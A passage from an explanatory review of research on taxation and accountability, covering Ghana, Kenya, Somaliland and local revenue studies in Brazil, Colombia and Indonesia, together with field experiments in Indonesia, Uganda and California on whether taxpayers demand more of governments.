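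These conditions are hard to separate. Between 1995 and the return of Ghana's value-added tax, the opposition entered parliament, the government cut the rate by almost half, and it ran a large information campaign. Any of these could explain the calm when the tax returned. Ethiopia had aid, an autocratic government and weak business groups all at once, so we can't tell from its history which of them prevented bargaining.

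Comparing Ghana before and after 1992 is more informative, because Rawlings led the government in both periods. Taxes rose most when he ruled by decree, and taxpayers won concessions only after he had allowed elections. Prichard's cross-national study with Salardi and Segal similarly suggests that people bargain more easily where they already have rights. Taxation may do more to strengthen existing representation than to create it.

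In later work on Ghana and Sierra Leone, van den Boogaard and Prichard warn that where conditions are unfavorable, taxation may be little more than enforced extraction. They found that publishing tax data was not enough to help taxpayers bargain. People engaged more where officials had already responded to complaints, even on a small scale, and where they felt safe attending public meetings.

### Somaliland and Kenya's 2024 protests

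Somaliland is a useful comparison because its government had neither oil nor aid. After it declared independence from Somalia in 1991, donors treated it as a breakaway region ineligible for aid. In 2012 the political scientist Nicholas Eubank argued that this lack of money forced the new government to share power. Quak (2019) explains in *Taxation and accountability*, a review of research for the British government, that Somaliland's government needed revenue from trade through the port of Berbera and had to negotiate with rival groups over control of the port to get it. People outside the government used its dependence on port revenue to press for representative institutions.

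Eubank estimates that Somaliland would have received about $70.5 million in aid by 2001 if it had been eligible, and argues that this could have reduced the government's need to bargain. The estimate helps show what would have happened otherwise, which most case studies don't address. But it covers only the amount of aid, and the political effect of that aid is still a guess. A government that wants foreign recognition also has a reason to look democratic, whatever its revenue. Eubank also gives some of the credit to herding communities, which had to cooperate over grazing land and water.

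Kenya provided a more recent test in June 2024. President William Ruto's government, struggling with its debts, proposed a finance bill with many new taxes, including one on bread. Young people organized protests online, without a party leading them. The government dropped some of the taxes, but parliament passed the bill on June 25. Protesters broke into the parliament building, and police fired on them. The next day, Ruto refused to sign the bill. In July he dismissed almost the entire cabinet and gave several of the vacant posts to opposition politicians. Dozens of people died during the weeks of protest.

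Most of Prichard's conditions were present, since the government needed money, the taxes were easy to notice and people could act together. But parliament, where the bargaining was supposed to happen, voted for the taxes. The absence of party leaders was also new. Prichard had doubted that Ghana's 1995 protests would have been nearly as successful without prominent politicians, but the Kenyans stopped a finance bill without them.

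The protesters' gains after that are less clear. In December 2024 Ruto signed a law that revived some of the rejected measures. The 2025 finance act left the main tax rates alone and relied more on enforcement, which suggests that the government still feared a revolt. But police again killed protesters in June and July 2025, during demonstrations that were as much about police violence as about taxes. Kenyan taxpayers had shown that they could block a tax, and the government had changed its ministers and its tax plans, but it had not given citizens any new institution for controlling it.

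### How far three countries can support the argument

Prichard derived five conditions from three countries and then used them to explain the same countries. With so many conditions and so few cases, we should expect them to fit. Prichard accepts that the sample is small, calls the policy advice preliminary and somewhat speculative, and recommends comparing similar localities within a country, where researchers can isolate one difference at a time.

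Researchers can also test individual claims on more countries. The case studies suggested, for example, that taxpayers sometimes withhold payment before an election to pressure the government. *Electoral Competitiveness, Tax Bargaining and Political Incentives in Developing Countries* examined tax collection before elections across the developing world and found no statistically significant change when it pooled all the elections. Such resistance may still occur before some elections, but the case studies alone would have made it seem more widespread than it is.

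Another worry is that a researcher looking for tax bargaining will remember the riots and overlook the many taxes that people paid without protest. Prichard replies that researchers are more likely to overlook the bargaining. Most of the episodes in his book do not appear in standard histories of the three countries, and only a handful of sources give even the Ghanaian protests much attention. He also argues that where some bargaining is visible, there is very likely more that isn't, such as when a minister quietly drops a tax. The first argument is convincing, and including Ethiopia, where little happened, also helps to address the worry. The second is weaker, because a government might also ignore taxpayers whenever they are quiet.

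The interviews raise a similar problem. Prichard gave special weight to whether the people involved perceived a bargain. But when he asked Ghanaian journalists and leaders of civic groups directly, most said that citizens had very little power over taxes or how the government used them. Prichard replies that taxation is always coercive, so people can be expected to describe it that way, and that it may still produce more accountability than oil revenue would. He may be right, but interviews can't do much to test the theory if they count as evidence only when people report bargaining.

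It is also impossible to know what would have happened in Ghana without the value-added tax. Prichard points out that the first bill parliament rejected and the first law the government repealed under public pressure both concerned taxes, which would be an odd coincidence if any other grievance could have had the same effect. But Ghanaians also protested repeatedly about petrol prices, often without knowing whether a tax or the world market had raised them. Prichard concedes that protests over prices alone do not count as evidence about taxation. Still, these protests suggest that people may organize against any increase in the cost of living that they can blame on the government, even if it collects no tax from them.

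## How local governments and officials treat tax and windfall money

Prichard recommended comparing localities within one country because they have so much in common. Two Brazilian towns, for example, share a constitution, courts, an electoral system and much of their culture, so these can't explain why one builds more schools. Local revenue also sometimes changes almost by accident, such as when a bank falls behind on its paperwork or an official estimate puts a town's population just above a threshold.

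But local studies can't fully test whether taxation leads to representation, because national law decides whether towns elect their officials. Residents who pay more local tax can't gain an elected council that their neighbors lack. Most local studies measure public services or corruption, and few measure political competition, which is closer to representation.

The windfall is often different too, because many towns depend on central government transfers that their residents help to fund through national taxes. This money is a windfall only in that the mayor doesn't have to collect it from local people.

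### Taxes and transfers in Brazil

In 1998 Brazil's national development bank began lending towns money to modernize their tax offices. Towns used the loans to update their lists of taxpayers, cross-check records and recover unpaid taxes. Gadenne (2016) used this program in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?* to find out what local governments do with extra tax revenue.

Towns chose when to apply, which would normally make it hard to isolate the loan's effect, since an energetic new mayor might apply for the loan and build schools at the same time. But towns waited between a couple of months and four years for the money, depending largely on how many staff the banks had assigned to the applications. Taxes and schools improved only after the loans arrived, whereas if energetic mayors were the cause, the improvement should have started when towns applied.

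The 339 towns that joined by 2009 collected about 10 reais more per resident each year, an increase of roughly 10 percent. For every 10 reais of new tax revenue, they added 0.32 to 0.45 classrooms per 1,000 school-age residents, an increase of 4 to 5 percent. An index of school quality, based on features such as computers and internet access, rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. At these towns' average cost per classroom, the new classrooms would have used 4 to 6 of those 10 reais, although the towns normally spent only 28 percent of their revenue on education.

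For comparison, Gadenne used a federal transfer that depends on population. Its formula has 14 usable thresholds, and a town that grows past one gets 12 to 14 reais more per resident. Towns can spend this money as freely as their own tax revenue, but the increase changed neither the number nor the quality of classrooms. Total public spending rose by about as much as the transfer did, so the towns did not use the money to cut taxes or pay off debt.

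Some of the transfer money may have gone to corruption. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues studied the same transfers in *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), using reports by federal auditors who visit towns chosen by lottery. According to Gadenne, they found that a broad measure of corruption was 14 percent higher just above the first four thresholds, and a narrower measure 33 percent higher. Gadenne found no such rise in towns that joined the tax program, but this evidence is weaker because it mostly compares different towns, some audited before they joined and others afterwards. The auditors examined earmarked federal grants, so their reports are only indirect evidence of how honestly a town spends its taxes or its general transfer.

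The towns in the tax program were larger and richer than most towns near a population threshold, so they might have spent any new money better. Gadenne checked this with a small group of towns that had both joined the program and crossed a threshold. These towns also built classrooms with tax money but not with transfers.

It is less clear that taxpayers' demands caused the difference, because Gadenne had no data on what residents asked for. The difference may instead have arisen because residents knew more about taxes than about transfers. The gap between the two kinds of money was smaller in towns with a local radio station, where residents could hear about the town's budget, which supports this explanation. The difference would also fit Timmons's theory that governments serve whoever pays, because the program brought new people and firms into the tax system, and middle-income Brazilians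 want more education spending than poorer ones do.

A mayor who depends on local taxes may also build schools because a more prosperous town will pay more tax later. Gadenne cites Ekaterina Zhuravskaya's finding that public services were better in Russian cities that could keep more of the tax they collected. This incentive comes from the government's need for revenue, so it works even if taxpayers never complain.

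Stephan Litschig and Kevin Morrison found that the same federal transfer did raise schooling and literacy in Brazil in the 1980s. The increases they studied were worth up to 2.5 percent of the local economy, compared with less than 0.3 percent in Gadenne's period. In the 1980s, towns had hardly any tax revenue of their own, yet their governments used a large windfall to educate people even with few local taxpayers to please.

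### Property taxes and oil royalties in Colombia

Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, made a similar comparison for 969 Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011. Property tax depends on the values in an official register, and a town's tax revenue jumps when the national geography institute updates its register. The law requires an update every five years, but towns waited more than eleven, and the institute mostly decided which towns to update next. Of 30 local characteristics that Martínez checked, including crime, migration and election results, only one was related to the timing of updates.

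The windfall was oil royalties, which rose and fell with the world price. Towns had to spend at least 75 percent of their royalties on education, health and water until they met national targets, which most had not met. They had to pass 15 to 25 percent of their property tax to an environmental agency, but could spend the rest as they liked. The rules therefore directed royalties, more than property tax, toward the services that Martínez measured.

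Property tax revenue nevertheless raised school enrollment and water quality, and made towns more likely to provide health insurance to all their poor residents. These effects were at least ten times as large as those of the same amount in royalties, which made practically no difference to any of these services. The published version, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2025), likewise reports larger effects for taxes in all three areas.

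Higher royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute a mayor, find the mayor guilty and remove them from office. Higher property taxes seemed to make this less likely, but the result was not statistically significant. Part of the difference may arise because officials who handle royalties have more spending rules to break. But the rules probably don't explain all of it, because the royalties bought so little.

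Colombian mayors could not run for re-election, so taxpayers could not directly vote a bad one out. They could still protest, and Martínez found that protests about public services became more common when property tax rose and less common when royalties did. The demand step predicts this pattern, but the difference could have been due to chance.

A later change in Colombian law, which redistributed royalties among municipalities in 2012, gives clearer evidence about whether governments need taxes less when they have other money. Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón (2025), in *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast*, found that towns that lost royalties tried harder to collect taxes, though not by enough to replace the lost money. Towns that gained royalties tried less hard, and their total income stayed about the same. This finding doesn't show whether taxpayers in those towns lost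 any influence.

### Steady taxes and volatile royalties

A careful mayor might spend taxes and royalties differently even if nobody monitored the spending. Property tax brings in about the same amount every year, while royalties can collapse with the oil price. A school needs teachers and repairs for decades, so it makes sense to fund it from property tax.

Cassidy (2023), in *Revenue Persistence and Public Service Delivery*, works this out in a model. Suppose that a share ρ of any increase in revenue survives from each year to the next, and that the government can save or borrow at an interest rate r. An extra 1 of revenue this year then adds

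(1 + r) / (1 + r − ρ)

to the government's lifetime resources, with future income discounted to its present value. If r is 5 percent, a permanent increase (ρ = 1) is worth 1.05/0.05 = 21, and a one-time increase (ρ = 0) is worth only 1. A government that wants to keep services level could therefore spend an extra 1 every year in the permanent case, but only about 0.05 in the one-time case.

Large projects widen the gap. A new clinic is expensive to start, and 0.05 a year may not justify the expense. A government could therefore build nothing during an oil boom, even if nobody stole or wasted the money. Martínez attributes this same result to weak accountability.

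To test the idea, Cassidy compared two windfalls in 348 Indonesian districts between 2001 and 2014. In 2006 the central government permanently raised its general grant to districts, with larger increases for sparsely populated ones. Oil-rich districts also received a share of oil and gas revenue, which changed sharply from year to year. Districts could spend both freely and faced the same oversight for each. They raised only about 7 percent of their revenue themselves, so local taxpayers contributed little.

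| Effect of an extra 1 million rupiah (about $100) per resident | General grant (permanent change) | Oil and gas grant (temporary change) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index of public services, in standard deviations | +0.60 | +0.12 |
| Public secondary schools per 10,000 people (1.2 at the start) | +1.31 | +0.26 |
| Doctors per 10,000 people (1.7 at the start) | +0.52 | +0.11 |
| Share of villages with a paved main road (64% at the start) | +5 points | +3 points |
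| Average change in yearly spending over the next five years, in rupiah per extra rupiah | +1.05 | +0.32 |

The permanent money had about five times the effect on the index, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates for single services are less precise, and the number of primary schools fell slightly. Spending followed the model closely. Three years after a permanent increase of one rupiah, districts were spending an extra 1.6 rupiah, as expected if they were paying the initial costs of new buildings, and spending later fell back.

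The oil-rich districts do not seem to have been more corrupt. In 2000, manufacturers there were less likely to report paying "gifts", which Cassidy interprets as bribes, than manufacturers in districts that neither grant affected much. Services in oil-rich districts also began to improve faster than elsewhere after 2001, when Indonesia first gave districts a permanent share of oil revenue. Indonesia was also transferring many powers to districts at the time, so this faster improvement is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two grants.

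Evidence from Indonesia shows that a local government can turn windfall revenue into schools and clinics without depending on its taxpayers, provided the windfall lasts. A permanent tax increase might have improved services even more than the permanent grant did, but Cassidy couldn't test this because there was no comparable increase in local taxes to study.

The objection about volatility is most damaging to the Colombian results, where the rise in property tax lasted and the changes in oil royalties did not. Martínez replies that towns were more cautious in spending royalties, but not by enough to explain the gap, and that services had not improved even after seven years, so the towns were not just waiting to complete large projects. Towns invested nearly all the extra money from both sources in buildings and equipment, but only property tax increased the number of schools. Volatility also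 cannot easily explain the prosecutions, since a careful mayor would not break the law because revenue was unstable.

Gadenne found that Brazil's transfers varied less from year to year than local taxes did. Towns that crossed a population threshold typically spent about five years in the lower half of their new bracket, not much less than the seven years for which Gadenne could observe towns in the tax program. Leaving out towns that dropped back across a threshold did not change the results. A mayor might still trust taxes more, because the town controls its own tax office but not the official population estimate. But volatility alone is unlikely to explain why the transfers led to no new classrooms.

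Similarly, Martín Besfamille and colleagues, cited by Cassidy, found that Argentine provinces adjusted their spending when a relatively steady grant changed, but not when oil and gas royalties did. A study that compares taxes only with royalties will therefore tend to overstate the effect of taxation.

### Does the money change political competition?

A mayor who builds classrooms for taxpayers may face the same elections as before. Brollo and colleagues also studied who runs for mayor. In their theory, a mayor who receives a large transfer can steal more and still provide the services voters expect, which makes office more attractive to dishonest people. They found that larger transfers lowered the quality of candidates, as measured by education. Voters in these towns therefore had worse candidates to choose from, although their rights had not changed. Worse candidates cannot explain Gadenne's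 results for schools, however, because taxes and transfers had different effects even during a single mayor's time in office.

The most direct evidence comes from the political scientist Carlos Gervasoni, who compared Argentine provinces in *A Rentier Theory of Subnational Regimes* (2010). He found that provinces that receive very large federal transfers and collect hardly any tax of their own were less democratic, even after he allowed for their level of development. They had weaker electoral competition and fewer checks on the governor.

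Argentina has only 24 provincial-level governments, and its rules for sharing revenue favor provinces with smaller economies, which may differ politically in other ways. Gervasoni also puts more weight on heavy public spending than on the lack of taxpayers. He concludes that the spending made people economically dependent on the provincial government, so few could risk opposing it. If a governor can use public jobs and contracts to keep people quiet, taxing them as well would not necessarily make them freer to object. The cross-national results on windfalls are ambiguous in the same way.

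Other studies found little effect on elections. Joining Brazil's tax program did not change a mayor's chance of re-election. In Indonesia, neither grant had a strong effect on the number of candidates, the winner's margin or whether the incumbent returned to office. If anything, the general grant reduced competition slightly more than the oil and gas grant did, although it did much more for services. Services there improved with no sign that voters had gained power over the people who provided them.

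### What officials thought when told about oil money

Elected leaders depend on civil servants to deal with taxpayers, and those officials might lose interest in the public once their salaries come from oil money. Sigman, Harris and colleagues, in *Do Bureaucrats Contribute to the Resource Curse?*, tested this in 2017 with more than 3,000 central government employees in Ghana and Uganda. Another experiment tested members of parliament.

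Sigman and colleagues told a randomly chosen third of the officials that government bodies would receive at least $500 million more from oil over the next few years, while tax revenue would probably stay the same. This is close to the change in the small model of the ruler's choice. Another third heard about the $500 million but not where it would come from, and the rest heard nothing. All of them then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

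- Public servants who are overburdened with work may delay responding to taxpayers.
- Governments may spend more in districts that help them get elected.
- A public servant may divert government revenue to pay for a critically ill relative's medical care.

In the two countries combined, news of oil money made no statistically significant difference to any of the answers. The one change in the predicted direction was in Ghana, where officials who heard about oil were more willing to delay responding to taxpayers, by 0.13 points on the five-point scale. The share who strongly disagreed with such delays fell from 74 to 69 percent. Ugandan officials moved slightly the other way, but not by enough to rule out chance.

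Sigman and colleagues had expected supporters of the ruling party to react most, because they might share in the oil money. In Ghana, low-paid officials without political connections reacted instead, and their average rose by 0.34 points. Sigman and colleagues suggest that these officials expected others to get the money and lost interest in serving the public. The researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the data, and it attributes the reaction to resentment among officials rather than a weaker need for taxes.

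The null results have limits too. Sigman and colleagues recruited whichever officials they could reach in the two capitals, and measured their opinions rather than how long taxpayers waited. Most officials already told interviewers that they rejected delays, and a single sentence about oil may do little to change a view formed over a career. Twenty years of oil revenue could have a larger effect.

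The Ghanaian result is also fragile. Sigman and colleagues made twelve comparisons in the two countries, enough that one could easily appear significant by chance. The result also appears only in the comparison between officials who heard about oil and those who heard nothing. Officials who heard about $500 million from an unnamed source, and did not assume it was oil, were at least as willing to keep taxpayers waiting as those who heard about oil. Ghanaian officials may therefore have been reacting to the prospect of more money, whatever its source.

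## Experiments in which taxed citizens demanded more

Sigman and colleagues asked officials how they would treat taxpayers. The demand step depends on whether taxpayers themselves ask more of a government than other people do.

Surveys of African citizens suggest that taxpayers demand more of their governments. *Putting Up or Shutting Up* (Broms 2015) found that people who pay taxes take more interest in politics, which is a precondition for demanding anything of a government. *Beskattning och institutionell kvalitet* (Broms 2016), a later summary in Swedish, gives the sample as nearly 25,000 people in 20 countries. The third of them who paid income or property tax followed public affairs more closely and discussed politics more often than the rest. *The Illusory Leader* (McGuirk 2010) used surveys from 15 African countries and found that where governments had more resource revenue, people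 thought the state enforced taxes less strictly. People who thought so cared less about regular, honest elections.

Taxpayers may be more interested in politics for reasons other than tax. In a poor country, someone who pays income tax probably has a formal job, more schooling and a home in a town, all of which make politics easier to follow. *How are They Spending my Taxes?*, an analysis of surveys from more than 20 countries, found that citizens who comply with taxes are more interested in politics, but people who follow politics may also feel a stronger duty to pay. McGuirk's chain has a similar weakness, because someone who has lost faith in the state may expect little from either its tax collectors or its elections. Broms used an instrumental variable to argue that paying taxes causes the interest, but most things that determine who pays tax could also affect political interest in other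 ways. An experiment avoids these problems by assigning the tax at random.

### A simulated tax in an Indonesian district

The political scientist Laura Paler ran such an experiment in 2010 in Blora, a poor farming district on Java. The district government got most of its revenue from central government transfers and expected more from a nearby oil and gas field. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) describes the experiment, and her dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012), gives the full figures.

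Canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults at home during the three months before an election for head of the district. They paid each person about half a day's farm wage for taking part, and asked them to show how they would divide the money among household expenses. The next step differed between two randomly chosen groups:

- People in the tax group had received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40). The canvasser took 4,000 of it as a tax, laid it on a board that stood for the district budget, and added 6,000 from other sources.
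- People in the windfall group had received 10,000 rupiah and kept all of it. The canvasser laid a separate 10,000 on the board and explained that 8,000 of it stood for central transfers, oil and gas money and other windfalls.

Everyone therefore ended up with 10,000 rupiah in their pocket and 10,000 on the board. Both groups also learned the same amount about the size of the budget, so better information could not explain any difference between them.

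Paler then split each group in half. One half learned how the district had spent its budget in 2008, and the other heard neutral facts from a statistical yearbook. On average, people believed that about 55 percent of the budget went to services and programs for citizens, but the true figure was about 30 percent. Canvassers also told those who received the spending information about two recent corruption cases and showed them how much the district's 46 elected representatives spent on their own salaries and benefits.

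Paler measured the results with survey questions and a postcard on which people could tell the district government that they were satisfied or that they wanted it to do a better job. To return the card, they had to walk about ten minutes to a mailbox within a day. Because this took a little effort, the card is more believable than answers that take none. For example, when canvassers asked people whether they would vote in the coming election, 99 percent said yes, although turnout in Indonesian local elections averaged about 69 percent.

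| Percent of each group | Windfall, no spending figures | Tax, no spending figures | Windfall, with spending figures | Tax, with spending figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want to learn more about the district budget | 73 | 77 | 79 | 85 |
| Returned the postcard | 77 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| Asked for better government, minus those satisfied | 71 | 77 | 78 | 75 |
| Think leaders are doing worse than expected | 34 | 34 | 77 | 79 |

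The tax made people more willing to monitor the government. With the two information groups combined, 81 percent of the tax group wanted to learn more about the budget, compared with 76 percent of the windfall group. This five-point gap is about half the gap between people who had finished primary school and people who had not. But the result depended somewhat on the question. When canvassers asked about learning more about the government in general, the gap was three points and could have been due to chance. There was no gap when they asked whether people should pay more attention to the government.

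The two groups returned their postcards at the same rate and were about equally willing to contact an official or join a demonstration. But among people who had not heard the spending figures, the tax group's cards were more critical, by six points on Paler's measure. The measure counts a dissatisfied card as one and a satisfied card as minus one, so a person who switches from satisfied to dissatisfied moves it by two. The share of people who asked for better government rose by only three or four points. When canvassers asked about the election, the tax group was no less likely to support the incumbent, although only 458 people answered.

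The six-point gap disappeared among people who had heard how the district spent its money. This information raised the windfall group's score from 71 to 78 and hardly changed the tax group's, so people who thought of the budget as oil money and transfers were as unhappy about its misuse as people who thought of it as their taxes. Ross's cost–benefit model predicts the opposite, that taxpayers who learn they get little for their money will be the angriest. The finding fits better with Gadenne's evidence from Brazil, where taxes and transfers had more similar effects in towns with a local radio station. The gap may also have closed partly because the tax group had little room to become more critical, since about four in five people returned the postcard and nearly all of them asked for better government.

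### Why the tax mattered in Blora

Paler looked for signs that people resented losing the 4,000 rupiah. Resentment should have made the tax group more eager than the windfall group to gamble for a chance to win 4,000, but the two groups were equally willing. The exercise did change people's beliefs about the budget. Beforehand, people guessed on average that taxes supplied 30 percent of the district's revenue. Afterwards, the tax group put the figure at 38 percent and the windfall group at 10 percent. People in the tax group were also more likely to think that the budget was relevant to their daily lives and that its money belonged to citizens rather than to the district government. Paler therefore attributes the effects to a sense of ownership rather than resentment.

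However, the tax group was only slightly more likely to say the money belonged to citizens (80 percent, compared with 77 percent of the windfall group). Most people in Blora felt that public money was theirs even just after a canvasser had told them it came mainly from elsewhere, so taxation can't add much to that feeling.

The exercise also changed the windfall group's beliefs about the budget more than the tax group's. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from telling people how little they contribute, rather than from the tax. Both groups became more interested in the budget than they had been before the visit, when 71 percent wanted to learn more. But everyone went through some version of the exercise, so we can't tell how much of that increase was due to the tax.

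Loomas and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis in Paler's published article with the original data and code. Of the eight claims they checked, they reproduced three precisely and four approximately, but could not reproduce one even approximately. Small discrepancies are expected because Paler calculated the p-values with random simulations, which give slightly different results each time. The reanalysis makes it unlikely that the main findings come from calculation errors, but only a new experiment could show whether other people would respond in the same way.

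### Paying to punish a leader in Kampala

Paler's taxpayers could only send a message to their government. The political scientist Lucy Martin designed a game in which they could punish a leader directly, and tested whether they would give up their own money to do it. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, reports on sessions with 371 people from three low-income neighborhoods of Kampala, Uganda's capital, in 2012. Each game had a Citizen and a Leader, both played by local residents, and used real coins worth 100 Ugandan shillings each. It had three steps:

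1. In the tax version, the Citizen received ten coins as a wage. The experimenter took five of them as a tax, doubled them, and gave the Leader ten coins as a group fund. In the grant version, the Citizen received only five coins and kept them, and the Leader received a group fund of ten coins that nobody had paid in.
2. The Leader divided the ten coins in the fund between the two players.
3. The Citizen could pay one coin to have the experimenter take four coins from the Leader.

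The two versions differed only in the source of the fund. In both, the Citizen had five coins and the Leader had ten when the Leader divided the fund. The tax was compulsory, so Citizens could not bargain by threatening not to pay it. Players changed partners every round and nobody received the coins taken from the Leader, so a Citizen who cared only about money would never punish the Leader.

Most Citizens were nevertheless willing to punish the Leader. Before learning what the Leader had done, they told the experimenter which divisions they would punish, and Martin used their answers to calculate the smallest payment each Citizen would accept. The average was 408 of the fund's 1,000 shillings in the grant version and 460 in the tax version, an increase of 12.7 percent, or about half a coin.

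Martin expected a larger effect among people who knew taxation from experience. Among men aged 20 or older who earned wages, taxation raised the average demand from 362 to 470 shillings, or 30 percent. These men differed from other participants mainly in demanding less when they were not taxed. When taxed, they demanded about as much as everyone else. Of the three characteristics, only age made a clear difference to the effect. Taxation had almost no effect on 18- and 19-year-olds, who made up nearly half the sample, while the estimates for sex and wages were too imprecise to show much.

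### Loss aversion with numbers

Martin's explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum of money more than one enjoys gaining it. People judge gains and losses from a reference point, and Martin assumes that for a taxpayer this is income before tax. Let y be income, t the tax rate and G the value of what the government gives back. The citizen's position relative to the reference point is then

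x = y(1 − t) + G − y = G − ty.

An untaxed citizen has x = G, so anything the government provides is a gain. A taxed citizen first loses ty and must get that much back to break even.

Let u(x) be how much the citizen values being at x. Loss aversion means that u is steeper below zero than above it. The citizen punishes the leader when

β · [u(if the leader gave back everything) − u(what the citizen actually got)] > c,

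where c is the cost of punishing and β is how much satisfaction this person gets from punishing for each unit of value lost.

As an invented example, suppose the government has 10 to spend, from either a tax of 10 or a windfall. Each unit gained is worth 1 and each unit lost is worth −2, with β = 0.5 and c = 4. The leader returns 4 and keeps 6.

- The untaxed citizen has gained 4 when a gain of 10 was possible. The shortfall is worth 6, so punishing brings a satisfaction of 0.5 × 6 = 3. That is less than the cost, and the citizen lets it go.
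- The taxed citizen is 6 below the reference point and could have been level with it. Each of those units counts double, so the shortfall is worth 12 and punishing brings a satisfaction of 6. The citizen punishes.

The untaxed citizen punishes only a leader who returns less than 2, while the taxed citizen punishes any leader who returns less than 6.

The effect should have been weaker in Martin's game, because the experimenter doubled the tax. A Leader who passed back five of the ten coins returned everything the Citizen had paid. With the same invented numbers, the taxed Citizen's threshold falls from 6 to 3.5, still above the untaxed Citizen's 2.

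The model also predicts that taxation should have the largest effect on people who care moderately about misuse, because those who care very little will not punish with or without a tax, and those who care a great deal already punish mild offenses. Martin found roughly this pattern after ranking the Citizens in each version from least to most demanding and comparing those at the same rank.

### Testing for a fairness norm

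People might instead demand more when a leader spends tax money because they think anyone who handles it should meet a higher standard. If so, bystanders should enforce that standard too. In 2013 Martin tested this with 649 people in Kampala by adding a third player, the Observer, who had ten coins and paid no tax. The Observer now decided whether to pay one coin to take four from the Leader.

The smallest payment to the Citizen that Observers would accept was almost the same in both versions, about 393 shillings when the fund was a grant and 390 when it was a tax. The margin of error is about 28 shillings either way, so the test rules out an effect as large as the one among Citizens who paid the tax themselves.

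This is good evidence against a general norm about tax money. It is weaker evidence for loss aversion, which may be hard to separate from a belief that whoever paid into a fund deserves something back. One player in the original game wanted more than the Leader "since my money was taken as a tax," which could express either a loss or a claim to repayment. When Martin asked Citizens in the three-player game which division would be fairest, those who had paid the tax named an amount about 54 shillings higher than those who had not. Only 70 people answered, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is nearly the same as the effect in the original game.

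Paler and Martin both gave people money and then took some of it back, but they explained the results differently. If Paler is right about ownership, a government or a campaign group could make people more demanding by persuading them that oil money is theirs. Persuasion will do little if Martin is right about loss, because people would have to pay something themselves. Martin's third-party test is more direct, because Paler's evidence against loss comes from hypothetical gambles that people may have found confusing.

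### From half a coin to politics

The sums in both experiments were small. Paler's tax was worth about 40 cents, and Martin's players earned an average of $1.83 for a three-hour session. Real taxes are far larger, but they wouldn't necessarily have larger effects, because punishing a leader is also harder outside the experiments. A Citizen in Kampala gave up one coin to punish a leader, and the fine always followed. The Ghanaians who marched against value-added tax in 1995 risked their lives. No single marcher could expect to change the outcome, so many people who would pay a coin to punish a leader would leave a protest to others.

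Playing the game only once removes every strategic reason to punish, so any punishment that remains must come from how people feel about the money. But a one-shot game also leaves out most of what happens in tax bargaining, and it can't show whether the feeling lasts. Martin's players had held the coins minutes before they lost them, whereas an employee whose tax comes out of every paycheck may come to think of take-home pay as normal income. In the model, the reference point would then be y(1 − t), a taxed citizen would have x = G like anyone else, and taxation would have no effect.

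Paler's results may also have depended on prompting, because the effects appeared just after a canvasser explained where the district's money came from. Outside the experiment, 93 percent of households in Blora had paid some tax in the past year, yet few people knew much about what the head of the district did. Such prompts do not always work, and experiments in Ghana and Uganda found no difference between tax money and windfalls.

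To get closer to politics, Martin ran a survey experiment in nine Ugandan districts. People saw pairs of imaginary officials accused of embezzlement and chose which one they would rather see punished. They chose officials accused of stealing taxes 62 percent of the time and officials accused of stealing foreign aid 42 percent of the time. The difference is large, but people had to choose one official even if they wanted both punished, so the answers show which theft they consider worse, not whether they would tolerate the other.

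Events in Uganda show the same contrast. In 2012 investigators found that almost $20 million in aid had disappeared from the prime minister's office, and Martin found no reports of protests about it. The same year, market vendors in the town of Lira, who paid fees to the city, dumped garbage in front of city hall because the city had stopped collecting it, and collection soon resumed. But the vendors were also losing customers because of the garbage, so they would have had a strong reason to protest even if they had paid no fees.

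None of these experiments measures how a government responds. Martin estimates very roughly that paying teachers from local taxes could raise the share who are in their classrooms from 43 to 49 percent, if the game's effect carried over. That assumes the officials in charge of teachers would give parents what they demanded. A government can also respond by abolishing the tax, as Uganda's did after its graduated tax, which every adult man had to pay, became a rallying point for the opposition.

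Real elections provide some evidence that taxation changes behavior. Broms (2019), in *Taxation and Turnout in Swedish Municipalities*, followed Swedish towns from 1979 to 2018 and found that more people voted in municipal elections after local tax rates went up. Swedes vote for parliament on the same day, and the result held after Broms accounted for parliamentary turnout, so a general rise in political interest does not fully explain it. But a local dispute could have both led a council to raise taxes and brought out more voters. Randomized campaigns to collect real taxes address this problem more directly.

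### Offering California voters a say

The small model of the ruler's choice also included the reverse assumption, that people are more willing to pay taxes if they get a say. The sociologists Isaac Martin and Jennifer Nations tested this with real taxes in *Taxation and Citizen Voice in School District Parcel Tax Elections* (2018), a study of 236 ballot measures in 83 California school districts between 1997 and 2010. In each, voters decided whether to approve a parcel tax, a fixed yearly charge on every piece of property, to pay for public schools.

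Some measures promised a citizens' committee to oversee the spending. Others set the tax to expire, so the district would have to ask voters again. Because some districts are much more willing to fund schools than others, Martin and Nations compared measures within the same district. After they adjusted for the size of the tax and other features, measures that promised a committee got 3.7 percentage points more support than those that didn't, and taxes that expired within five years got 5.7 points more than taxes with no end date. In the raw averages, measures got about 70 percent of the vote with or without either provision.

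California requires a two-thirds majority for these taxes, and the average measure received only slightly more than that, so a few percentage points of the vote could decide the outcome. Measures with a committee were 31 percentage points more likely to pass, and those that expired within five years were 32 points more likely.

School boards chose what to promise and when, so the study is not an experiment. Many boards hire consultants to poll voters before writing a measure. A board may add a citizens' committee when it expects a close vote, or improve its whole campaign after a defeat. The Santee district near San Diego, for example, lost a vote in March 2004 and tried again in November with almost the same text plus a citizens' committee, annual audits and other accountability provisions. Martin and Nations found that their estimates barely changed when they controlled for whether a measure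 was the district's first. They still warn against expecting a 31-point gain everywhere, since boards probably made these promises where the promises would matter most.

An expiry date also reduces the total a homeowner pays, and the models adjust only for the yearly amount. Some voters may have wanted a smaller commitment and cared little about being asked again. The committees are better evidence of an exchange, because they gave taxpayers some oversight without reducing what they paid. But a committee that reviews spending is a modest concession, and these voters could already reject the tax.

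## Experiments that found no difference between tax and windfall money

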